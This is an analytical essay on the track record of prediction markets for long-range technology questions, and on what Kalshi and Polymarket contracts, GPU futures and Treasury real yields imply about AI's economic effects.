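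| Claim | Year of the price | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer becomes Go champion before 2020 | 1997 | about 60% | Yes |
| Physicists confirm the Higgs boson by 2005 | 2001 | 77% | No (2012) |
| HIV is curable by 2005 | 2001 | 14% | No |
| A moon base exists by 2025 | 2001 | 50% | No |
| Someone wins the Feynman Grand Prize by 2020 | 2000 | 65–75% | No |

The prices average 54%, but only one of the five events happened. If the prices had been accurate and the events independent, there would have been an 11% chance of at most one happening. This fits Hanson's impression that the odds on play-money exchanges were often too optimistic, but doesn't prove it, because five claims are very few and people probably quoted these because they were exciting.

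The Go claim is the only one about AI, and its price of 60% favored the correct outcome more than 20 years ahead. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) also dates superhuman play to 2017. Finney had read the 60% as a sign that the market's players did not expect a computer champion soon. They were right about that too, but a single deadline so far away gave almost no guidance on the year a computer would win.

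On the one question where the two can be compared, the real-money market did slightly worse than the play-money exchange, though Hanson had expected it to do much better. The exchange had a claim whose price corresponded to the year in which somebody would win the Feynman Grand Prize. According to *Re: Feynman prize in 3-4 years?* (2000), a message to the same mailing list as Finney's, the price implied a date in the mid-2020s through most of 1997 and 1998, and about 2018 by July 2000. The Foresight Institute's real-money odds reached 50% at around 2016. Both the 2018 and 2016 dates were too early, and the exchange's estimate from 1997 and 1998 was closer to the truth.

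### DAGGRE and SciCast

Two larger markets followed between 2011 and 2015, with money from IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. A team at George Mason University that included Hanson ran both. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events, and its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology.

DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions at a time and 300 users a month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). Users received a total of about $3,000 a month for taking part, but nothing extra for being right. SciCast was much bigger, with 10,000 participants and 130,000 forecasts over 540 days (Twardy, 2018, *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*).

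#### Linking the questions

Both markets let forecasters link questions, so that a change in one answer automatically changed others. In an example from George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts of science and technology events and innovations* (2014), forecasters link honeybee deaths to the cherry harvest. If they then raise their estimate of how many bee colonies died over the winter, the estimate of the harvest falls.

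Here is how this works with invented numbers. Forecasters see a 30% chance of heavy bee losses. They put the chance of a good cherry harvest at 40% after heavy losses and 80% otherwise. The overall chance of a good harvest is therefore:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%

If a bee specialist's trade raises the chance of heavy losses from 30% to 60%, the same calculation lowers the harvest forecast by 12 points, to 56%, even though nobody has traded on cherries.

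A fruit grower can also trade on the link between bee losses and the harvest. If she raises the market's estimate of the chance of a good harvest after heavy bee losses from 40% to 50%, under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule with *b* = 100 points, she gains 22 points if losses are heavy and the harvest is good, and loses 18 if losses are heavy and the harvest is poor. She gains and loses nothing if losses are light. Hanson's rule is the only market scoring rule under which such a trade leaves the forecast of bee losses unchanged.

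Keeping all the forecasts consistent is a serious computing problem. A market with 600 yes/no questions has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations of answers, far too many to store. In *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) address this with a Bayesian network, which stores only the direct links between questions and calculates the rest from them. They report that their methods easily supported live markets of that size. SciCast let users add their own links, but required a large bet for any link that needed a lot of extra computing.

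The system also frees money that a trader can't lose, much as Polymarket does when it exchanges sets of NO contracts for cash. Someone who holds both sides of a question can immediately use the guaranteed payout for other bets. This would be a real advantage for contracts that take five years to settle.

The same design would suit forecasts of AI's effect on jobs. A labour economist could trade on what unemployment will be if an AI system passes a demanding test of office work, without judging whether one will pass. An AI researcher could then trade on whether one will pass, and the overall unemployment forecast would adjust as the market's estimate of that chance changed. The conditional forecasts would still be subject to the confounding that affects any conditional price.

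#### How accurate was SciCast?

Twardy reports that SciCast had an average error of 0.3 over 619 completed questions, compared with 0.5 for tossing a coin. These are probably Brier scores added up over both sides of a yes/no question, since giving each side 50% scores exactly 0.5 on that measure. If so, SciCast did about as well as someone who always puts 61% on the right answer, which is clearly better than guessing but not impressive.

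With cash prizes, the error fell to 0.1, the same as always putting 78% on the right answer. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015), in *SciCast*, describe a contest that ran from November 2014 to March 2015. It offered $2,250 to spend at Amazon to each of the 15 best forecasters and $225 to each of the next 135, about $64,000 in total. They had already found that small payments for activity produced dramatic bursts of forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

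Prizes may well have improved the forecasts, but some of the gain could have come from the choice of questions. A four-month contest mostly rewards forecasts on questions that will resolve soon, which are easier to forecast. A sponsor who used the same format for contracts on employment in 2031 could not determine the winners until 2032.

IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testing found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than current benchmarks. It doesn't name the benchmarks, so the 40% may or may not be relative to a simple average of the same people's forecasts. That would be the most useful comparison, because an average needs no market.

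DAGGRE's record is even harder to assess. It competed in an IARPA forecasting tournament, but detailed team scores are hard to find, according to *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, asked people for probabilities and combined them. *Research summary prediction polling* puts it 40% ahead of the other teams, so DAGGRE's market, which linked its questions, did not beat a well-run poll.

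### Questions that outlast the market

SciCast's 619 completed questions all opened and settled within 540 days, so none tested a forecast more than 18 months ahead. Some had much shorter deadlines, including one about whether a Pentagon project on mobile internet hotspots would enter its third phase by June 2015.

SciCast did include questions about more distant events, but its funding ended in June 2015, before the answers were known. One question was whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017, and Amazon made its first such delivery in December 2016. IEEE Spectrum's *Question Authority* invited readers to answer another, about when an exascale supercomputer, one capable of a billion billion calculations a second, would appear on the Top500 list of the world's fastest machines. One appeared in May 2022.

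In 2013, the SciCast team's slides used the date of the first 1,000-qubit quantum computer as an example question. D-Wave sold a specialised machine with more than 1,000 qubits in 2015, but general-purpose machines reached that number only in 2023. Even if SciCast had stayed open, the result would have depended on which kind of machine the question covered.

A sponsor of long-term AI contracts therefore has to guarantee that the market will last. The sponsor could put the money to run the market and settle the contracts in a trust at the start, so that they don't depend on anyone renewing a grant.

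#### Do newer records reach further ahead?

Hypermind, a play-money market that gives small cash prizes to its best traders, has run since 2014, and most of its questions last many months or several years. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the company's own analysis of 1,141 settled markets, found that prices differed from how often events happened by about one percentage point on average. Hypermind has been well calibrated for twelve years without traders risking their own money, which suggests that play money was not the main weakness of the older markets.

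But 70% of Hypermind's markets were about elections and geopolitics, and only 4%, about 46 markets, were about science, technology or health. The analysis also combines trades from the whole life of each market. It counts a price from two years before settlement the same as one from the final week, when the answer may be almost obvious, so the combined result could hide large errors in early prices.

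The same report includes scores for technology questions on the two biggest real-money exchanges, measured halfway through each market's life. For science, technology and health combined, the Brier score was 0.103 on Polymarket and 0.192 on Kalshi. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Each score is based on only about 30 or 40 markets, and the two exchanges had different questions, so the gap between them probably means little. The forecasts are also short-range, since halfway through a six-month market only three months remain.

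The magazine Asterisk (2026) published a larger analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket by the head of the AI forecasting company FutureSearch. He selected 6,797 markets that could be useful to somebody and scored the settled ones 7, 30 and 90 days before they ended. Only about a quarter of the markets lasted 90 days or more. Heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy in those markets, but he found no significant relationship in shorter ones. Page and Clemen had found no effect of trading volume on accuracy in Intrade's markets. If the newer result holds, paying for liquidity could improve accuracy more in long markets than in short ones, although heavily traded questions may simply have been easier to forecast.

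Neither analysis scores the prices of technology markets a year or more before settlement. We also can't assume that people who forecast well over three months will forecast well over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to learn how short-range and long-range accuracy are related as questions with 2030 deadlines settle, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report on its large forecasting tournament.

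Long Bets, run by the Long Now Foundation, takes real-money wagers on distant events of social importance, including technology. In 2002, for example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The two sides of a bet put up equal stakes, so there is no price to read as a probability. The winnings go to charity. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern evaluated the site as a prediction market and judged it dysfunctional.

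#### How many settled claims would be enough?

Past markets supply only a handful of long-range claims at all prices combined, too few to test whether prices matched the frequency of events. For example, testing whether events priced at 30 cents happen 30% of the time or only 20% would take about 84 independent settled claims, all priced at roughly 30 cents at a similar time before settlement. With *n* such claims, the standard error of the observed frequency is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*, so 84 claims make the ten-point gap twice the standard error. Detecting a five-point gap by the same standard would take about 336.

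AI contracts will also provide less evidence than the same number of independent contracts, because their outcomes are correlated. If employers adopt AI quickly, employment of accountants, claims adjusters and bookkeepers could fall below the contracts' thresholds at the same time. With a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes, 24 occupational contracts would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

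A sponsor could build a track record faster by opening five-year contracts with the same wording every year, so that one group settles annually after the first five years. The sponsor should score each group only after its deadline has passed, using prices from five years, three years and one year before settlement, and should include contracts that almost nobody traded. If the Foresight Exchange's organisers had published scores this way, we would now have up to three decades of evidence on how far to trust market prices on long-range technology questions.

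## What do today's markets say about AI and the economy?

Kalshi and Polymarket already list contracts on unemployment, layoffs, productivity and the cost of computing power. The table gives 2026 prices for those most relevant to AI. All are on Kalshi except the last, which is on Polymarket.

| Contract | Price of YES | Date | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rises above 8% before 2030 | 60 cents | Mid-2026 | Not reported |
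| US unemployment rises above 9% before 2030 | 47 cents | Mid-2026 | Not reported |
| US unemployment rises above 6% during 2026 | 23 cents | Early March | $392,404 for all ten thresholds |
| Productivity grows by more than 2% a year, 2026–31 | 60 cents | 18 November | Not reported |
| Productivity grows by more than 2.5% a year, 2026–31 | 36 cents | 18 November | Not reported |
| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 | 42–45 cents | Early 2026 | Not reported |
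| More tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 | 83 cents | 9 April | Over $30 million |
| Renting an Nvidia H200 chip costs over $5 an hour on average in August | 30 cents | 6 August | $4.4 million for all chip contracts |
| Anthropic is worth $1.50–1.75 trillion when it goes public | 66 cents | November | $319,365 for the whole market |

Several of these prices are months old and may have changed a lot since. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that Kalshi's price for the S&P 500 passing 8,000 during 2026 fell from 72 cents on 13 October to 6 cents on 20 November, as investors sold AI-related shares.

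### Unemployment before 2030

The unemployment prices come from Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*, which also lists a price of 75 cents for a rate above 7%. None of these contracts mentions AI. They settle as YES if unemployment is above the threshold in any one month, even if the cause is a banking crisis or a pandemic.

We can compare the prices with the 12 US recessions since 1948. The last column counts those in which the monthly rate went above each threshold during the recession or its aftermath.

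| Threshold | Price | Past recessions above it |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 75 cents | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| 8% | 60 cents | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 9% | 47 cents | 3 of 12 (25%) |

Unemployment passed 9% in three recessions, which began in 1981, 2007 and 2020. Traders Union counts three besides the pandemic, presumably including the mid-1970s recession, when unemployment reached exactly 9.0% but did not exceed it. Traders Union also gives the deadline of the 7% contract as "by 2030" in one place and "in 2030" in another, so that row may not be comparable with the others.

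Even if one recession before 2030 were certain, this record would suggest a price of about 25 cents for the 9% contract. The other 22 cents could reflect a fear that AI will displace workers, or an expectation that the next recession will be unusually deep. The price could also be too high, since some people may be buying the contract as insurance, and anyone betting against it has to wait until the end of 2029 to collect, while buyers can collect as soon as the rate passes 9%. Kalshi pays interest on open positions, which reduces the cost of waiting.

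Traders Union describes one contract that did mention AI. Traders saw a 78% chance that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas would report AI as the leading reason for US job cuts in May. The firm relies on the reasons employers give, and an employer with falling sales may prefer to say it is reorganising around AI. AI could also be the leading reason without accounting for most of the cuts.

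### Technology layoffs

The contract on technology layoffs shows that a question about jobs can attract a lot of money without a sponsor. In early March, Kalshi's *Employment* page showed a volume of $937,174 and odds that implied a price of about 70 cents. *A Tech Layoff 'Fear Gauge'* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that by 9 April traders had put in more than $30 million and the price was 83 cents. Volume would have had to double every week to grow that much in about five weeks. Kalshi's chief operating officer cited growth of 20% a week, so the figures may not all measure the same thing.

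YES pays if layoffs in the information sector exceed the 2025 total of 447,000. That sector includes film studios, broadcasters and newspapers as well as software publishers. Chepkova reports that industry trackers had counted roughly 80,000 to 100,000 technology job cuts in the first quarter. At that rate, the year's total would be 320,000 to 400,000, below the threshold, but traders thought YES very likely. Either they expected layoffs to accelerate or they knew the official count covers more than the trackers do. Chepkova notes that some traders were exploiting such differences between sources.

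Companies had attributed only about 20% of the year's confirmed technology layoffs to AI. Some were replacing full-time employees with contractors, which adds to layoffs even if the amount of work stays the same. The contract could also miss much of AI's effect, because a company that stops hiring can shrink without laying anyone off.

### Productivity and AGI

The productivity contract has a clearer link to AI, and Kalshi presents it as a question about whether AI will raise productivity. According to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026), it settles on the Bureau of Labor Statistics index of output per hour in nonfarm businesses. The rules use the index's average yearly growth from 2026 to 2031, so a bad year in the middle doesn't matter if later years make up for it.

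The two prices imply a 40% chance that productivity will grow by 2% a year or less, a 24% chance of growth between 2% and 2.5%, and a 36% chance of faster growth. EconoTimes estimates that the midpoint is about 2.2% a year. Productivity has grown at that rate both since 1947 and since the end of 2019, though it grew by only 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Traders seem to expect productivity to keep growing at its recent pace, with a substantial chance of faster growth.

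The difference between these rates is modest over five years. Output per hour would rise by 7.7% at 1.5% a year, 11.5% at 2.2% and 13.1% at 2.5%. Even the higher threshold is far below explosive growth, and a price of 36 cents doesn't show how much of that chance is for growth far above 2.5%. Kalshi would need thresholds of 4% or 6% to measure that.

Productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if a recession closes the least efficient firms, output per hour may rise while output falls. And because 2026 is the starting year, any boost AI gives to productivity that year raises the base and makes later growth harder to achieve.

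The contract on AGI is about technology rather than the economy, and its settlement may depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce. According to *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides whether an event meets a contract's rules. One dispute involved a contract on the audience of the 2025 Oscars, which Kalshi was to settle once a major news source had published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi settled on the first. If an AGI contract had similar rules, a bold announcement could settle it as YES even if the company qualified the claim a day later.

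### Do the prices fit together?

The prices come from different months, so any comparison is rough. Traders Union also reported a 16% chance of a recession in 2026 and a 45% chance in 2027. Earlier in the year, Kalshi's traders gave a 23% chance that unemployment would rise above 6% during 2026, when they expected a rate of about 4.5% for March. Since the 1940s, unemployment has not risen that quickly without a recession. Either traders became more optimistic between March and mid-2026, or the unemployment price was too high. By 8 November the price of a 2026 recession had fallen to nearly zero, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026). The mid-2026 prices for the years up to 2030 may therefore also be out of date.

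The unemployment and productivity prices can be checked against each other. Suppose AI lets employers produce the same output while unemployment rises from 4.5% to 9%. Employment falls by about 4.7%, so output per worker rises by 4.9%. Spread over five years, that adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, it would grow by about 2.5%.

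If every future with unemployment above 9% also had productivity growth above 2.5%, the contract on productivity growth should cost at least about 47 cents, but it costs 36. So at least 11 of the 47 points must come from futures in which unemployment is very high but productivity growth is not, as one would expect after an ordinary financial crisis. The true share could be much larger, because the two prices are also consistent with the two outcomes never occurring together.

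By the same reasoning, at an AGI price of 42 cents or more, at least 6 points must come from futures in which OpenAI achieves AGI before 2030 but productivity grows by no more than 2.5% a year through 2031. Some traders may think firms will adopt the technology slowly. Others may expect OpenAI to declare AGI early, with little effect on the economy.

MacAskill's bet on 15% growth in GDP per head within a year is consistent with these prices. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) notes that the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. If output per hour rose by 15% in one year and stayed flat in the other four, it would average 2.8% growth a year and settle the 2.5% contract as YES. That contract should therefore cost at least as much as the chance of such a year before 2031, and its price of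 36 cents is above the 20% chance at which the bet breaks even.

Taken at face value, the prices imply a high risk of mass unemployment and a fairly normal outlook for productivity. That looks more like fear of a severe recession than a forecast that machines will do most of the work. But the prices may be inconsistent with each other, because traders in one contract may not have looked at the other, and trading to correct an inconsistency is worthwhile only if both contracts are liquid.

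### How much money is behind the prices?

Neither Traders Union nor EconoTimes gives a volume for the contracts that run to 2030 or 2031, so it is unclear whether a few enthusiasts or a large crowd set the prices. The contracts on how high unemployment will go in 2026 give some idea of the likely volume. They had attracted $392,404 by early March, or about $39,000 per threshold, even though they would settle within a year.

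Kalshi's total volume was about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026), *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*. Nearly half of that was in parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen.

Volume also overstates how much money is at stake, because it counts every trade. If two people pass the same contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten contracts, but only one remains open. The number of open contracts is a better guide to how much people stand to lose if the price is wrong.

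Even a heavily discussed AI contract can have a wide spread. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* divides the possible valuations into seven bands. In November, when the company was already preparing its IPO, YES on the most likely band cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents. Since the two together pay $1, the NO price means that someone selling YES could get only 62.7 cents, a spread of 5.6 cents.

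Someone who bought YES on all seven bands would have paid about $1.12 and could have collected at most $1. The midpoints between the buying and selling prices add up to about 99 cents, so they are a better guide to the probabilities. The spread could easily be wider for a contract that runs to 2031 and has fewer traders.

### The price of computing power

AI companies rent much of their computing power by the hour, and people can now bet on the rental price of particular chips. *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026) describes Kalshi's contracts on five types of chip. The H200 contract in the table depends on the average hourly price over August, as reported by Ornn, a firm that tracks what people pay for hardware.

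These markets are small. By 27 July, Kalshi's chip contracts had a volume of $4.4 million and Polymarket's had $285,000. About 517,000 contracts were open on Kalshi, so the winners would collect about $517,000 in total. The research firm Allium found that two days before a contract closed, its price was typically about 10% away from the closing price. It concluded that companies couldn't yet rely on the contracts to protect themselves against higher costs.

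Kalshi uses the contracts to draw forward curves, which plot expected rental prices up to a year ahead. The curves it published were fairly flat. A flat price for an ageing chip is a sign of strong demand, because better chips normally make older ones cheaper to rent. But Roberts reports that the curves rely on past data, so they may partly project the recent past forward.

We also can't infer from the rental price how much computing power people will use. If demand and supply both grow tenfold, the price may not change at all. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, predicts that computing power will be a $10 trillion industry by 2030, and a flat price is consistent with his forecast and with far lower ones. To forecast AI spending, a market would need contracts on quantities, such as the number of chips installed or the electricity that data centres use. High rents could even be a sign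 that AI will affect the economy less, if they came from a shortage of chips that kept most firms from using AI.

#### Futures on an exchange

A company that rents thousands of chips needs a contract whose payoff grows with its costs. An event contract on whether the rent will exceed $5 pays the same $1 at $5.10 as at $10. A futures contract locks in a price for a later date, so the buyer gains the full amount by which the actual price exceeds the locked-in price.

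CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, planned to launch GPU rental futures on 5 October 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026). They would cover two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200, and each contract would represent one month's rent (财联社, *AI算力开启金融化时代*, 2026). The prices would come from an index that the data firm Silicon Data compiles.

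The launch depended on the CFTC. In August the commission asked for public comments on how exchanges should list such contracts (PYMNTS, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026). Campbell then reported that CME would not have approval in time for October (*Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). By 29 October the commission had received more than 100 responses, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026).

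These futures could provide better forecasts than futures on oil or gold. Someone who expects gold to be more expensive next year can buy it today and store it, so gold futures mostly reflect today's price plus interest and storage costs. Nobody can store an hour of computing, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, so the usual link between today's price and the futures price breaks down. The futures price then reflects the price traders expect, plus or minus whatever they will pay to avoid risk. Silicon Data already publishes its own forward curves for up to 36 months ahead.

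### How well do Kalshi's economic markets forecast?

Diercks and colleagues provide the best evidence on the accuracy of Kalshi's economic contracts. They used individual trades to calculate a full probability distribution for each day. They then compared Kalshi's inflation and unemployment forecasts on the day of each release since 2022 with the consensus from Bloomberg's survey of forecasters. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

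| Release | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. For interest rates, Kalshi's traders correctly predicted the most likely outcome the day before every Federal Reserve meeting. Federal funds futures, the traditional market for such forecasts, did slightly worse, but only because of one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a point.

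These are good results, but next month's unemployment rate is easy to forecast. It usually changes by about 0.1 points a month, so repeating the previous figure would have given an average error of about 0.1 points, as small as Kalshi's or Bloomberg's. That method would be of little use for predicting whether unemployment will pass 9% before 2030.

Diercks and colleagues also tested whether the whole distribution was accurate, using prices from 28 days before each release and from the release day. Low unemployment happened somewhat more often than the prices implied. If the 28-day prices were accurate, such a mismatch would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. They suggest that traders pay extra for contracts that pay out when unemployment is high. That would also inflate the prices of the contracts that run to 2030.

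Another weakness is that few people trade contracts on extreme outcomes, and the last price may be old. During 2025, Kalshi's prices implied much higher chances of inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy than surveys did, and neither happened that year. One year can't show that those prices were too high, but if they were, the price for unemployment above 9%, also an extreme outcome, may be too high as well.

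A much larger study covers about a million contracts and questions on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus, with horizons from hours to years. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes its finding that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. The study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. As with Hypermind's figures, the good overall result could hide poor long-range forecasts.

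Kalshi's traders also get quick feedback on monthly releases. Someone who misjudges March unemployment loses money in April and can correct her method before the next report. Traders have had dozens of chances to do this since 2022. The 9% contract will give them one result, perhaps not until January 2030, and they will have had no earlier contract of the same length to learn from.

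## What do bond and stock prices already say?

Long-term US government bonds trade in far greater quantities than any contract on Kalshi, and their prices should also depend on what AI does to the economy. The price of a bond that pays out in 30 years reflects how much people want money then compared with now, which either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe would change.

The relevant figure is the real interest rate, the return a lender earns above inflation. The US Treasury sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields show real rates for up to 30 years ahead.

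### Why expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. Lenders become scarce, so the interest rate rises. The standard relation is:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth in consumption

Impatience includes the chance of dying before spending the money. In an example from Chow and colleagues with impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

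Now suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will jump immediately from 2% to 30% a year and stay there. Expected growth is 7.6%, so the relation gives a rate of 8.6%. But it is exact only when growth is certain. When growth is uncertain, we have to average the value of a future dollar over both possibilities, using the stochastic discount factor, and a dollar is worth much less to people who have become rich. The result depends on how long the bond runs:

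| Time to payment | Real yield with no chance of a jump | Real yield with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 30 years | 3.0% | 3.8% |

An extra dollar would be worth almost nothing after 30 years of explosive growth, so nearly all of the 30-year bond's value comes from the 80% chance that growth doesn't jump. The 20% chance of a jump lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which adds only about three-quarters of a point to its annual yield. Even faster growth after the jump would add almost nothing more. A 20% chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years would raise the yield by about as much as a 20% chance of a jump. If the chance of a jump were 80% instead, the 30-year yield would be 8.7%.

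### What low rates implied in 2023

*AGI and the EMH*, published by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish in January 2023, used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) The 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. If investors were mistaken, anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates, and the paper estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the Treasury market alone.

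A yield of 1.6% is good evidence against the belief that AI will almost certainly transform the economy by the 2050s. It is much weaker evidence against a one-in-five chance of such a transformation, which would account for only about half of that yield.

The argument also depends on interest rates responding to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues tested this with professional forecasts for 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 depending on the method. Expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. They also excluded cases where growth forecasts moved by more than half a point between surveys, so the results provide little evidence about a jump of 28 points. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper still finds a positive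 relationship, for both expected and actual growth.

Evidence on how the fear of extinction affects saving is more indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. That supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has measured how a whole economy responds to the prospect of extinction.

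*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that informed investors have little reason to correct the interest rate. The post argues that a bet on early AI ties up their money until they are either dead or so rich that the winnings matter little, so they would do better to spend more now. This is a strong objection to holding the bet until AI arrives, but someone who bets on rising rates can collect as soon as other investors change their minds. For example, a bet against a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end would have done well between the end of 2022 and August 2026, when the bond would have lost roughly a quarter of its real value.

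### Why have real rates risen?

That loss happened because real rates rose. According to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), the yield at the August auction was the highest for a 30-year TIPS in nearly 25 years. The 10-year yield was 2.438% at a July auction (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*, 2026). If AI explained the entire rise in the 30-year yield since 2022, that rise would correspond to about a 33% chance that AI will bring explosive growth or extinction within 30 years.

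AI probably doesn't explain all of the rise in long-term yields. The asset manager AllianceBernstein, in *Proof Pending* (2026), takes high yields as a sign that investors expect AI to raise growth, but Tipswatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock. Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that the economy would settle at in the long run, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked at how markets moved when news arrived and found that neither AI news nor news about government borrowing explained that increase.

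### What happens when a laboratory releases a model?

Andrews and Farboodi also looked for AI's effect on Treasury yields, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the models.

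They then divided the releases using a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will appear. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to bring AGI closer.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could have produced the pattern. In one test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In another, they kept the dates but shifted the yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The table shows how likely changes this large would be if releases had no effect, after correcting for testing many bonds at once.

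| Releases | Trading days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 15 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| AGI date moved earlier (17) | 30 | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 15 | 97.6% | 100% |
| AGI date moved later (13) | 30 | 74.4% | 100% |

A third test checked whether yields fell more around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward more. Over the shorter window they did, and a relationship this strong would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time. Over the longer window the relationship was not statistically significant. There is therefore fairly good evidence that yields fell around releases, but weaker evidence that they stayed down for six weeks.

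The result doesn't depend on any single release. GPT-4 was an obvious candidate because OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but the pattern holds without it. Excluding certain sets of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

The standard argument implies the opposite, since faster progress should make both explosive growth and extinction more likely. Taken at face value, the falls mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points.

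These totals are hard to believe. The annual chance of an extreme outcome could fall by 2.93 points only if it was at least that high to begin with. By the standard relation, that alone would have added almost three points to real rates, yet the 30-year rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. A change in extinction risk also can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally, but the ratio of their prices moved at long maturities.

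Another explanation is that AI makes the economy richer without benefiting the people who buy safe bonds. If they expect AI to threaten their wages, they save more, which pushes yields down. In Maresca's model of this kind, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues argued in their original post that inequality matters less than this explanation implies, because the people who gain most from AI would have the most money and so the most influence on interest rates. But rich people also tend to save more of their income, so if AI's profits go mainly to them, some of the money may end up in government bonds.

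Faster growth could also make government debt safer by increasing tax revenue. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that two extra percentage points of growth a year would cut US debt from about 120% of GDP to 65% over 30 years, relative to a future without AI. They think this could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But if investors were reacting to safer debt, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

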